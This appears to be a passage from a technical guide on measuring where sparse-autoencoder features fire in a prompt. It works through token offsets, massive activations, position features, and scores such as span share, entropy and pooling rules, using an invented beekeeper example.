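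The two features are easy to distinguish when the name comes early, but when it comes last, both peak on "keeper", which ends both the name and the prompt. Adding a full stop helps only a little, because the two positions are then adjacent and an identity-span feature often also fires on the next token. The imaginary identity-span feature, for example, had an activation of 0.9 on "closed".

In a causal model, the activation at "keeper" also can't depend on whether more text follows. A final-token feature can therefore respond to a full stop, or to a clause that sounds complete, but not to the token's position as the last one. The imaginary feature fires on "keeper" in the sixth prompt because the sentence could end there.

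The prompt is still useful because it recreates the conditions of searches that read features at the end of a phrase, as Templeton and colleagues did with "The physicist Richard Feynman". It also puts eleven tokens before the name instead of one. If the activation on "keeper" differs greatly between the first and sixth prompts, the feature depends on earlier text or on position as well as on the name.

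#### Using more than one template

A single set of six sentences is weak evidence for a claim about a feature, because any one sentence may have quirks. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* shows how to expand a set systematically. Its controlled dataset puts 160 nouns, half of them animate, into plain frames such as "There is a dog" and "I see the dog", and 20 verbs into frames such as "I walk". Each sentence appears in the present and past tense, and the nouns appear in the singular and plural. Every sentence also has a version with an adjective or adverb beside the target word, and another that adds punctuation as well. Comparing these versions shows whether the extra tokens add activations.

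The same approach works for names if each frame continues after the name. The frames quoted above all end with the noun, which did not matter for a study of grammatical categories, but here it would make firing on the name indistinguishable from firing on the closing token. A feature will sometimes fire differently across templates, and those differences are worth investigating, so the results for each template should stay separate.

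### Marking the name by character offsets

The next step is to find which tokens spell the name. Searching for the tokens of "beekeeper" is unreliable, because a tokenizer may split the word differently on its own than after a space or a quotation mark. It is safer to find the word's characters in the full text, then use the tokenizer's character offsets to identify the tokens that cover them.

The part-of-speech study does this with an overlap rule. If the word occupies the characters from t_start up to but not including t_end, a token that runs from s up to but not including e belongs to the word when

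s < t_end and e > t_start.

In the first prompt, counting from zero, "beekeeper" runs from 4 to 13. Many tokenizers attach the space before a word to its first token, which gives:

| Token | Characters | Starts before 13 | Ends after 4 | Part of the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0–3 | Yes | No | No |
| " bee" | 3–7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "keeper" | 7–13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| " closed" | 13–20 | No | Yes | No |

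A stricter rule that accepted only tokens entirely inside the word would reject " bee", because that token includes the space before the word. If the model uses a chat template (the fixed markers around each turn), the offsets have to come from the text with the template already added, because the markers shift the position of every character.

The study uses the leftmost piece because the word's identity first becomes available to the model there. It avoids averaging the pieces because later ones might dilute the activations that carry the grammatical category.

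For a name, the activation at the last piece is the better one to use, because the model can't finish assembling the name before then. The first piece may well be enough to recognize a noun, but it is often too little to recognize a beekeeper. Averaging is still a poor choice, though here it is the first piece that lowers the result. In the earlier trace, the average of the two pieces would be 4.0, well below the 6.8 at "keeper".

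The safest course is to mark the whole span, keep every piece's activation and label the last piece separately. Later mentions also need their own labels. Danilov and colleagues' results for "you" and "I" suggest that this includes pronouns such as "he".

### Which token counts as final

"Final token" can mean the punctuation that ends a sentence, the last token of the prompt or the last token of the chat template. In a plain prompt with one sentence, the first two are the same full stop. The longer prompt about the beekeeper has two full stops, and only the second ends the prompt. In a chat model, the template adds turn-boundary markers after the prompt, often with the name of the role and a newline or colon.

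A model can hold quite different information at these positions. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) measured emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with probes, which are directions in the model's activity that each track one concept. The correlation between probe readings at the user's final token and at the colon after "Assistant" was only 0.11. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports a similar division between the last token of the instruction, which carries information about whether the request is harmful, and the template tokens that follow, which carry the signal to refuse it.

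Two studies could disagree about whether a feature fires only on the final token because one measured it at the full stop and the other at the newline before the reply. A researcher should decide which token counts as final before looking at the activations. Otherwise, a peak on any of half a dozen tokens near the end could count as a success. Recording the activation at each of these tokens and reporting each by name takes almost no extra work.

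Peaks on template tokens need extra caution if the SAE comes from a base model. The training text may have contained few or no chat markers, so a peak on one could be a response to unfamiliar input.

### Recording the traces

To get a trace, a researcher runs the prompt through the model, copies the vector at each token and passes it through the SAE. A hook, a short piece of code attached to a point in the model, copies the vectors. It must be attached at the point the SAE was trained on, which a layer number alone doesn't identify. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, number layers from zero and take the vector at the end of a layer. Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, take it before the first layer of GPT-2 small. At that point, the vector at the full stop contains only the full stop and its position,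 so no SAE could find the beekeeper there.

Some SAEs also need the vectors in a particular form. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, for example, each vector has to be centered and rescaled before it is encoded. Encoding the raw vectors would give wrong activations.

The model should also match the one the SAE was trained on, although researchers often relax this rule. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used three SAEs on chat models, two of which were trained on the corresponding base models. It resampled its texts 500 times and found that the top features for one of the models, Qwen, were stable. That shows the ranking doesn't depend on a few texts, but it doesn't show that the SAE suits the chat model. A more direct check is to measure how well the SAE reconstructs the activations recorded on the test prompts. If the error is far higher than on the SAE's training data, there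 is little reason to trust the traces.

Features can also become unreliable when a prompt is longer than the sequences the SAE was trained on. Chughtai and Lau's SAE was trained on sequences of 128 tokens. Beyond that length, its features fired erratically, and one that normally fires on arrows such as "->" also fired on "leep". GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each position, and the SAE's training data didn't include the later ones. Chughtai and Lau say that SAEs for Pythia, which encodes position differently, don't seem to have this problem. Exemplar prompts are usually short enough to avoid it.

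#### Padding and the first token

Software usually runs several prompts at once and adds padding tokens to the shorter ones until all have the same length. The first beekeeper prompt has 10 tokens and the second has 31, so the first would receive 21 padding tokens. The last position in its row would then hold padding instead of the full stop.

Padding also distorts averages. The activations of the earlier diffuse feature add up to 12.5, which gives a mean of 1.25 over the 10 real tokens. Dividing by all 31 positions gives 0.40, even if the feature doesn't activate on the padding. An attention mask, which marks the real tokens, prevents both errors as long as every later calculation uses it.

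The first token should also be left out of the scores, because its vector is often extreme for reasons unrelated to the text. Many models add a special start token, which is then the one to drop. Without one, the first word of the prompt is in that position, so no prompt should begin with the name. If padding goes on the left, the first real token is no longer at position zero, so the code should find it from the attention mask.

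Another reason to leave out special tokens is that many published SAEs exclude them. Delisle and Tan note that Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two public collections of SAEs, leave out start, end and padding tokens. *SAEScientist-Bench* also ignores special tokens when it scores a feature on a text.

#### Encoding before averaging

Researchers often want one number for a group of tokens, such as the naming span or the tail. To get it, they should encode each token first and then average the activations. Suppose a feature has zero bias and its pre-activation, the product of its encoder row and the token's vector, is 3 at one token and −3 at another. Averaging the two vectors before encoding would give a pre-activation of 0.

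- **Encoding first:** ReLU turns 3 and −3 into 3 and 0, and their mean is 1.5.
- **Averaging first:** the averaged vector has a pre-activation of 0, and ReLU leaves it at 0.

The feature fired clearly at one token, and averaging first erased it. With more tokens, the two calculations are

mean of max(0, z_t) and max(0, mean of z_t),

where z_t is the pre-activation at token t, including any bias. For a ReLU feature, the second is never larger than the first, and they are equal only if no positive pre-activation has a negative one to offset it.

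Averaging before encoding has little effect on a diffuse feature, which has a small positive value at nearly every token. But averaging first can reduce an identity-span feature to zero. The imaginary identity-span feature has activations of 1.2, 6.8, 0.9 and 0.4, which add up to 9.3. If its pre-activation is −0.3 at "gate" and −2 at each of the other five silent tokens, the ten pre-activations have a mean of −0.1, so averaging first gives 0, while encoding first gives 0.93. A researcher who averaged first would conclude that features for the beekeeper tend to be diffuse, because most of the features left would be diffuse.

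*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* correctly encodes every position of a model's reply before averaging. Averaging first is right only for an SAE trained on averages, such as a turn-averaged SAE. In early experiments described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a language-model judge chose turn-averaged features over per-token features 77% of the time as the more complete description of a turn. Turn-averaged features were less useful for picking out a particular turn from ten, succeeding 74% of the time compared with 95% for per-token features, partly because per-token features often respond to specific phrases.

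The recording should keep the full trace, since averages can easily be recomputed from it. For each token, it should include the text, character offsets, labels, activation and the length of the model's vector. The length helps detect the most serious artefact.

### Massive activations

In many language models, a few tokens have vectors far larger than all the others because a handful of each vector's numbers, called massive activations, can exceed the usual scale by several orders of magnitude. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found them mainly on first tokens and on delimiters such as full stops and newlines. One or two early blocks (a block is a layer's attention or its feed-forward network) add these values, and blocks near the end cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations last from layer 2 to layer 31 of 32, which includes nearly every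 layer where someone might look for a concept.

Later tokens attend heavily to these positions, whatever the text is about. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that from layer 3 of Llama 2 7B onward, attention was mostly concentrated on two tokens. Researchers still disagree about what triggers the values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute them to a feed-forward network that greatly amplifies vectors pointing in one direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an assumption behind this explanation holds in only a few models, and that a single number in the network's input determines whether the values appear.

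When locating features, where a massive activation falls matters more than what triggers it. *House of Cards* (2024) found that the massive activation in Mistral 7B falls on the first full stop when the text has no start token, and on the start token when the text begins with one. The first full stop in "The beekeeper closed the gate and went home." is also the last token. Without a start token, any feature that responds to the massive activation would therefore peak there and look like a feature for the beekeeper that fires on the final token.

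#### What massive activations do to an SAE

Delisle and Tan measured how much this distorts SAEs. They trained several SAEs on the middle layer of each of ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The SAEs for each model started from different random values but were trained on the same 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each SAE could use up to 64 features per token.

They ranked the features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. They also checked whether each feature had a close match in another SAE for the same model, meaning a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. The most important features were less reproducible than average in seven of the ten models.

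The cause was the first principal component, the direction along which the vectors vary most. Massive activations are so large that this direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. Each SAE reconstructed it from a different set of partly aligned features. These made up about 1% of the features in use, but in the worst affected models they filled the top of the importance ranking. When Delisle and Tan removed this direction before training and restored it afterwards, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 5.5% to 73% in GPT-2 and from 6% to 99.5% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

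A massive activation can distort a trace in two ways. Features that rebuild it produce a false peak at the affected token. Other features can falsely read zero there, because only 64 features can be active at once. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen 2.5 7B, about 63 of the SAE's 64 active features were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction. If the full stop is such a token, a beekeeper feature could read zero there even though the model's vector contains information about the beekeeper.

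The usual remedy of dropping the first token works in some models but not others. The table shows how much of the variance lies along the dominant direction when Delisle and Tan leave out different tokens:

| Model | All tokens | First position left out | Special tokens left out too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
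| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

For Llama, it is best to add the start token and then exclude it, because without a start token the problem persists at later positions. Gemma improves only when all special tokens are excluded. In Pythia and Qwen, the extreme vectors also occur on ordinary tokens, so no rule based on position or token type will exclude them all.

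#### Removing the affected tokens

A rule based on vector length is more general. Delisle and Tan tested it on Qwen3 8B by dropping any token whose vector was more than 5, 10 or 20 times the median length. At layers 7 and 18, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of tokens and reduced the dominant direction's share from over 99% to under 3%. At layer 30 of 36, the cutoffs of 5 and 10 still worked, but 20 removed nothing. Ten times the median is therefore a reasonable starting point. The median should come from a larger sample of text at the same layer, because a ten-token prompt is too short to give a stable one.

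The trace should have no value for the affected tokens, because a zero would count as evidence that the feature didn't fire. The SAE's own output is also unreliable on these tokens, especially if it was trained without extreme vectors, as the Qwen Scope SAEs were. When Delisle and Tan trained an SAE for GPT-2 this way, its error was 0.09 times the variance on ordinary tokens but 3.5 times the variance when they included the extreme ones. An error greater than the variance is worse than guessing the average vector every time.

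If the full stop itself is over the limit, the prompt can't show whether the feature has a final-token pattern at that layer. In a model like Mistral 7B, adding a start token may solve this. Another option is to put a neutral sentence in front, so that its full stop comes first and has the massive activation instead.

Screening the features also helps. Delisle and Tan excluded every feature whose decoder direction had a squared cosine of 0.01 or more with the dominant direction. This removed 0.7–3.9% of features, depending on the model, and 77.5–96% of the 50 most important remaining features then had a match in another SAE. A filter like this should come before picking features by their effect under ablation, because otherwise most of the chosen features in the affected models may have nothing to do with the content of the text.

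### Features tied to position

Some features respond to where a token is, whatever the text says. Chughtai and Lau studied the simplest case, the input to the first layer of GPT-2 small. There, each vector is the sum of one part for the token and one for its position, so they could calculate the activation of every feature for every possible combination. They scored each feature by averaging its activation over all tokens at each position and taking the highest of these averages:

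p_i = max over positions of (mean over tokens of f_i).

Only about 50 of the 24,576 features had high scores. Most of these covered a range of positions, but the first few positions each had one or more features specific to them. This makes it easy to confuse position with name in short prompts. If every sentence begins with "The beekeeper", then "keeper" is always the third token, and a feature for the third position will look like one for the name.

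Sun, Stolfo and colleagues identified position features in Gemma 2 2B from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. They projected each vector onto a feature's decoder direction so that the SAE's threshold would not hide a gradual trend. At layer 5, they found one feature that is strongest at the beginning of sentences, another that is strongest at the beginning of paragraphs and a third that varies with distance from the start of the text. In most sentences about the beekeeper, the name comes near the beginning, so the sentence-start feature could easily be mistaken for an identity-span feature.

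Shifting the text by a few tokens exposes these features, but each shift tests only the distances that it changes. The table gives the number of tokens before "keeper", counted from three starting points:

| Version | From the start of the text | From the start of the sentence | From the start of the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beekeeper closed the gate … | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It was late in the day. The beekeeper closed the gate … | 9 | 2 | 9 |
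| The same, with a new paragraph after "day." | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Late in the day the beekeeper closed the gate … | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Adding a sentence in front doesn't change the name's position in its own sentence, so a feature that tracks distance within a sentence would pass that test. It would fail only when the extra words come inside the sentence, as in the last version. A paragraph break has to make sense in the text, because stray line breaks don't affect the paragraph feature.

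A feature for the beekeeper should fire on the name in all four versions, though its activation will change somewhat because the added words alter the context. A fall from 6.8 to 6.1 would be unremarkable, but a fall to 0.5 would suggest that the feature depends mainly on position. To test a peak at the full stop, a researcher can lengthen the tail instead and repeat the change in the absent prompt. A position feature will respond the same way whether the sentence is about a beekeeper or a goalkeeper.

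## Scoring one prompt: share, ratio and spread

Even after these checks, "mostly on the name" is only an impression of a trace. A score replaces that impression with a number calculated from the trace, but every score ignores part of the trace. Several scores also depend on how long the prompt is or how late the name comes, so the same feature can look localized in one prompt and diffuse in another.

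The sentence "My neighbour Ana is a beekeeper and she left early today." brings out most of these problems. It has 13 tokens if the tokenizer splits "beekeeper" in two. Suppose three features fire on it as follows, with invented values:

| | My | neighbour | Ana | is | a | bee | keeper | and | she | left | early | today | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
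| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Positions 6 and 7 form the naming span. Only positions 6 to 13 are eligible, so the zeros before them don't show how a feature responds to the name. We assume the prompt has no start token or massive activations to keep the arithmetic simple. Feature A is close to the identity-span pattern, B to the final-token pattern and C to the diffuse pattern.

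### Shares of the total

The two simplest scores are fractions of the feature's total activation:

span share = activation on the naming span / total activation in the prompt

final-token share = activation on the last token / total activation in the prompt

Feature A has a total of 12, of which 2 + 8 = 10 falls on the name, so its span share is 10/12 = 0.83. Its final-token share is 1/12 = 0.08. Feature B has a span share of 1/10 = 0.10 and a final-token share of 9/10 = 0.90. Feature C has a span share of 3/10 = 0.30 and a final-token share of 1/10 = 0.10. The name takes up two of the eight eligible tokens, so a perfectly even trace would have a span share of 0.25, only slightly below C's.

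Researchers who study image models use the same calculation. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests methods that explain a model's answer to a question about a picture by giving each pixel a relevance value. Its "relevance mass accuracy" is the relevance inside the outline of the right object divided by the relevance in the whole image. The paper's reason for preferring this to measures of overlap is that they reward an explanation for covering the entire object, even though the model may have used only part of it. Span share has the same advantage, since it gives a score of 1 to a feature that fires only on "keeper" and not on "bee".

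The same paper pairs this score with "relevance rank accuracy". For an object with K pixels, rank accuracy is the fraction of the K highest relevance values that lie inside the object. Here the name has two tokens, so K is 2. A's two highest values are both on the name, so it scores 1.0. B's are on the full stop and "keeper", and C's are on "keeper" and "she", so both score 0.5. In the image experiments, the same version of each explanation method nearly always scored best on both measures. On a two-token name, rank accuracy is much too coarse, and here it can't separate a final-token feature from a diffuse one.

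A span share also depends on what counts as the name. If only the first piece counted, as in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, A's share would fall from 0.83 to 0.17. If only the last piece counted, it would be 0.67. One of C's two highest values is on "she", which refers to the beekeeper, and counting that pronoun as part of the name raises C's share from 0.30 to 0.50. Each choice is valid, but two span shares are comparable only if they use the same one.

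Activation before the name should be measured as a separate share, because a low span share alone would suggest that the activation came after the name. Suppose a feature fires at 6 on "neighbour", before the name, and at 2 on "keeper", in the name. Its span share is 0.25, but the activation on "neighbour" can't be a response to the name.

### Span ratio and the order of the tokens

Span ratio compares rates instead of totals:

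span ratio = mean activation on the naming span / mean activation on the other tokens counted

The span ratio depends heavily on which other tokens are counted. C's mean activation is 1.5 on the name and 0.64 on the other 11 tokens (a total of 7), so its span ratio is 2.36. The ratio is this high partly because five of those 11 tokens come before the name, and their zeros pull the mean down. On the six eligible tokens after the name, C's mean is 1.17, which gives a span ratio of 1.29.

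The error grows with the amount of text before the name. If 50 tokens came before "bee" instead of five, and C were silent on all of them, C's all-token ratio would be 12. A researcher could then report strong localization for a feature that fires almost evenly from the name onward. Silent tokens before the name don't affect span share, because they add nothing to the total.

The first token can cause the opposite error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that the residual-stream vector at the first position is generally more than ten times as long as those at other positions. If that made C fire at 15 on "My", the mean of the other 11 tokens would be 2 and the all-token ratio would drop to 0.75. Counting only eligible tokens prevents both errors unless the prompt begins with the name.

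Attention can carry information about the beekeeper forward to the eligible tokens, so even they are not a neutral background. For this reason, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), who studied directions in a model's activity that represent concepts in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, took their comparison tokens only from texts and images without the concept. That comparison is right for deciding whether a feature detects beekeepers at all, but deciding where in a sentence it fires requires a comparison within the sentence, and anything attention has carried forward is part of the answer. A span ratio near 1 can therefore come from a diffuse beekeeper feature or from a feature that fires on any text, and telling them apart requires a matching prompt that lacks the concept.

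Share and ratio are two forms of the same measurement. If S is the span share among the tokens counted, k the number of tokens in the name and m the number of other tokens, then

span ratio = S/(1 − S) × m/k.

For A, S/(1 − S) is 5. If we count all 11 other tokens, m/k is 5.5 and the ratio is 27.5. If we count only the six eligible ones, m/k is 3 and the ratio is 15. Because m/k depends on the token counts and not on the feature, a span ratio means little without those counts.

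### Spread

Neither score measures directly how widely a feature's activation spreads. Entropy does. First divide each activation by the total over the eligible positions, so that the results, p_t, add up to 1. Then

H = −Σ p_t log p_t and normalized entropy = H / log n,

where n is the number of eligible positions and a silent token contributes zero. The normalized score is 0 when all the activation is on one token and 1 when every eligible token has the same amount. With logarithms to base 2, B's two values of 0.1 and 0.9 contribute 0.33 and 0.14, so H is 0.47. Dividing by log 8, which is 3, gives 0.16. The normalized entropy is 0.47 for A and 0.97 for C.

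Entropy clearly separates C from the other two, but it can't show whether a feature fires on a name or a full stop. If B's values were swapped, with 9 on "keeper" and 1 on the full stop, its entropy would still be 0.16, while its span share would rise from 0.10 to 0.90. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) makes it a basic requirement that any measure of how concentrated a set of numbers is stays the same when the numbers are rearranged, so no such measure can show where in a text a feature fires.

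For the same reason, entropy can't distinguish a continuous run from scattered spikes. A feature that fires at 3 on four consecutive tokens has the same entropy as one that fires at 3 on four alternate tokens. The length of the firing episodes does distinguish them, since it is four tokens for the first feature and one for the second. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* notes that features for concepts commonly fire at scattered positions across a context.

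Tokenization affects entropy too. If the tokenizer had kept "beekeeper" whole and A had fired on it at 10, A's span share would still be 0.83, but its normalized entropy would be 0.29 instead of 0.47. Splitting a name into several tokens can therefore make a feature look less concentrated even when its share on the name is the same. Adding up the activations on those tokens and treating the name as one position avoids this.

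Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures against six criteria, most of which economists had first proposed for measures of inequality. Two versions of Shannon entropy failed all six, though neither was the normalized version used here. Only the Gini index, familiar from statistics on wealth, passed every one. To calculate it, sort the activations from smallest to largest and take

G = 1 − 2 Σ (a_k / total) × (n − k + ½)/n,

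where a_k is the kth smallest. A high value means concentrated activation, the reverse of entropy. Over the eligible positions, G is 0.73 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.15 for C.

One of the six criteria is that duplicating a set of numbers should leave its score unchanged. If A's eight values occurred twice, its Gini index would still be 0.73, but its normalized entropy would rise from 0.47 to 0.60, so the Gini index is safer when a text repeats itself. For a single short prompt, the two measures rank the three features in the same order, and entropy is easier to relate to a number of tokens. 2^H is the number of equally active tokens that would have the same entropy, which is 2.7 for A, 1.4 for B and 7.6 for C.

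Papers on SAEs also calculate entropy over things other than a trace, so a published figure may not be comparable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) calculates it over the vocabulary items on which a feature fires. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines this with an entropy over positions, and labels a feature positional when it fires on many different words but at few positions. One such feature fires at the start of sentences.

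### How length changes the scores

If we add 20 tokens on a neutral subject after the full stop, C fires at 1 on each of them and A does not fire on any.

| Score | A, 13 tokens | A, 33 tokens | C, 13 tokens | C, 33 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span share | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Span ratio, all other tokens | 27.5 | 77.5 | 2.36 | 1.72 |
| Span ratio, eligible tokens | 15.0 | 65.0 | 1.29 | 1.44 |
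| Normalized entropy | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Gini index | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Mean over the prompt | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

Both features behave the same at the name in both prompts. In the long prompt, C's span share falls to a third because every extra token adds to the total, and A's span ratio almost triples because every extra token adds a zero to the mean in the denominator. Someone comparing these scores between the short and long prompts might wrongly conclude that C had moved away from the name and that A had become more specific.

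Span share is stable when the feature doesn't fire on the added text, and the eligible-token ratio is fairly stable when the feature keeps firing at a similar rate. Researchers don't know in advance which kind of feature they have, so it is better to control the length of the text.

Switching to the Gini index doesn't help. Its rise from 0.73 to 0.92 is correct under another of Hurley and Rickard's criteria, which requires a measure to treat a set of numbers as more concentrated when zeros are added. The equivalent number of tokens describes both cases better, staying at 2.7 for A and rising from 7.6 to 27.4 for C.

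One way to control for length is to score the same number of tokens after the name in every prompt. With a limit of six tokens, the longer prompt gets exactly the same scores as the shorter one. The last token may fall outside this window, so it needs a separate entry.

Matching the prompts is another. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, compared 19 ways of reducing a passage to one vector. For concepts that depend on specific words, she rewrote each passage without them and kept the two versions within 25 tokens of each other in length, so that no method could separate them by length. Most of her passages had 300 to 500 tokens. In a 13-token prompt, a 25-token difference would outweigh every other difference.

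Extra text can also lower a feature's final-token share by adding a second closing token. Suppose the added text ends with a full stop, and B fires at 9 on both that full stop and the first one. B's total is now 19, and its final-token share drops from 0.90 to 0.47. The first full stop accounts for another 0.47, so B still fires almost entirely on closing tokens, but a score that counts only the last one misses half of that activation.

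### Pooling a trace into one number

Many studies never calculate these shares. They pool each trace into a single number and compare that number between texts. The usual choices give quite different pictures of the three features:

| Pooling rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Last token | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Mean over 13 tokens | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Sum | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Highest mean over three adjacent tokens | 3.67 | 3.00 | 1.67 |

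B and C have the same mean and the same sum, although B fires almost entirely on the full stop and C fires on every eligible token. The maximum separates B from C but is similar for A and B. The last token's value is high only for B, so A looks as weak as C. No pooled value can establish a firing pattern, because pooling discards the positions, but pooling does determine which features a study finds.

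A search that reads the last token will mostly return features like B. *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses SAE features to choose examples for training a chat model, pools at the last token because only that position can draw on the whole text. Last-token pooling scored 4.18% on the paper's combined measure, slightly higher than the 3.68% for mean pooling. But a feature that fired earlier may not fire again at the last token, and A barely fires there.

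The mean treats every token alike, so it dilutes a short signal. If A's sentence were part of a 1,000-token document and A were silent on the rest, its mean would be 0.012. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, met this problem with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind of probe averages its score over all the tokens:

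score = (1/n) Σ w · x_t,

where w is the probe's direction and x_t the vector at token t. A few harmful lines in a long prompt barely change that average. Kramár and colleagues replaced averaging with a maximum in one design. Another takes the highest weighted average over any ten adjacent tokens, which rewards a sustained signal more than a single spike. The last row of the table is a simplified version with three tokens and no weights. Its values would stay the same in the 33-token prompt.

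Taking the maximum is common in work on SAEs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses it to reduce the effect of length and repeated cues. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, uses it because its labels apply to whole texts while its detectors score single tokens. But the maximum still depends on length, because adding tokens can raise it but never lower it. A noisy feature will therefore tend to have higher maxima in longer texts. For example, one stray activation of 9 in a thousand tokens would give C the same maximum as B.

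There is some evidence that the strongest tokens are the most informative. Goldberg and colleagues found that many tokens inside a passage labeled with a concept score no higher than tokens from texts without it. When they detected concepts using only the tokens with extreme scores, they got F1 scores of 0.64, 0.70 and 0.45 on three text datasets, compared with 0.51, 0.52 and 0.28 for averaging and 0.42, 0.45 and 0.21 for the last token. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Performance fell when they included tokens beyond the top 5–10% of scores within the labeled passages. They used concept directions rather than SAE features, but the result suggests not averaging over a naming span, because a low activation on "bee" would then obscure an informative peak on "keeper".

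The best rule also depends on the purpose. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) applied three rules to text about companies' environmental, social and governance records. The last token worked best for environmental content, and the maximum worked best for social and governance content. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* pooled the same per-token traces by maximum and by sum. Per-token features picked out a turn from ten 95% of the time with maxima and 87.0% of the time with sums. When the task was to describe the text as completely as possible, the maximum did better in one comparison and the sum in two others. Maxima pick out rare, specific features that identify a text, while sums favor features that fire on many of its tokens.

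The choice of pooling rule makes only a small difference on average. Across 17 concepts and three models, Agarwal's best rule had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. Six of those concepts are easy under almost any rule, and the gap was larger for concepts of medium difficulty, between 0.042 and 0.113. The method used to construct the concept's direction made a much larger difference overall, about 0.15. Agarwal pooled the model's vectors rather than SAE feature activations, so these figures may not apply to a sparse trace, where many values are exactly zero.

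### Small denominators, thresholds and silent prompts

A feature that fires at 5 on both pieces of the name and nowhere else has a span ratio of 5/0, which is undefined. Adding a small constant to the denominator avoids this. *SharedSAE* (2026), a study of an image-generating model, adds one when it calculates each feature's share of the activation of all features. In a span ratio like this one, however, the choice of constant determines the result. A constant of 0.01 gives a ratio of 500, and 0.1 gives 50.

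Other studies set a minimum for the denominator. Luo and colleagues measured persistence by dividing by how much the activity in a feature's direction rises when the feature fires. If that rise was close to zero, they excluded the feature instead of stabilizing its score. Agarwal interprets a ratio of steering effects only when the effect in the denominator is larger than 0.01. Both rules make sense where a tiny denominator means there was nothing to measure. In a span ratio, a tiny denominator means that the feature fires almost exclusively on the name, so excluding such cases would discard the clearest identity-span features. Span share needs no remedy here because it is 1.

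But span share can mislead when activations are weak across the whole prompt. A feature whose only activation is 0.02 on "keeper" also has a span share of 1. The total needs to be reported with the share, and it is reasonable to count a prompt as silent when its total is below a set minimum.

Thresholds for single tokens need more care. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, ignores activations at or below 1% of the highest value in a feature's top examples. If A's highest value anywhere were 40, the threshold would be 0.4, which keeps every activation in the example. A fixed threshold is riskier. At 1.5, A's span share rises to 1.00 and B's falls to 0. C keeps only its values on "keeper" and "she", so its span share becomes 0.50 and its normalized entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.33, which makes a diffuse feature look concentrated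 on two tokens.

Hurley and Rickard object to counting values above a threshold because the result depends so much on the threshold chosen. They also object to counting all nonzero values, because a tiny value then counts as much as a large one, which makes the count useless when there is noise. Shares and entropy use the size of each activation, so very small values hardly affect them and a threshold is rarely necessary.

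The SAE applies its own cutoff before it outputs the trace. Some SAEs set every activation below a fixed level to zero, and others keep only the k largest at each token. Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that a barely active feature can therefore disappear for a single token and then return. For a typical feature, 5–11% of firing episodes were followed by exactly one inactive token and then another episode. When they joined the episodes across these gaps, the average persistence of the features in a layer rose by 10–44%.

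Scores based on totals are much less sensitive to such gaps. If C didn't fire on "left", its single eight-token episode would split into episodes of four and three tokens, and its mean episode length would fall from 8 to 3.5. Its span share would only change from 0.30 to 0.33, and its normalized entropy from 0.97 to 0.91.

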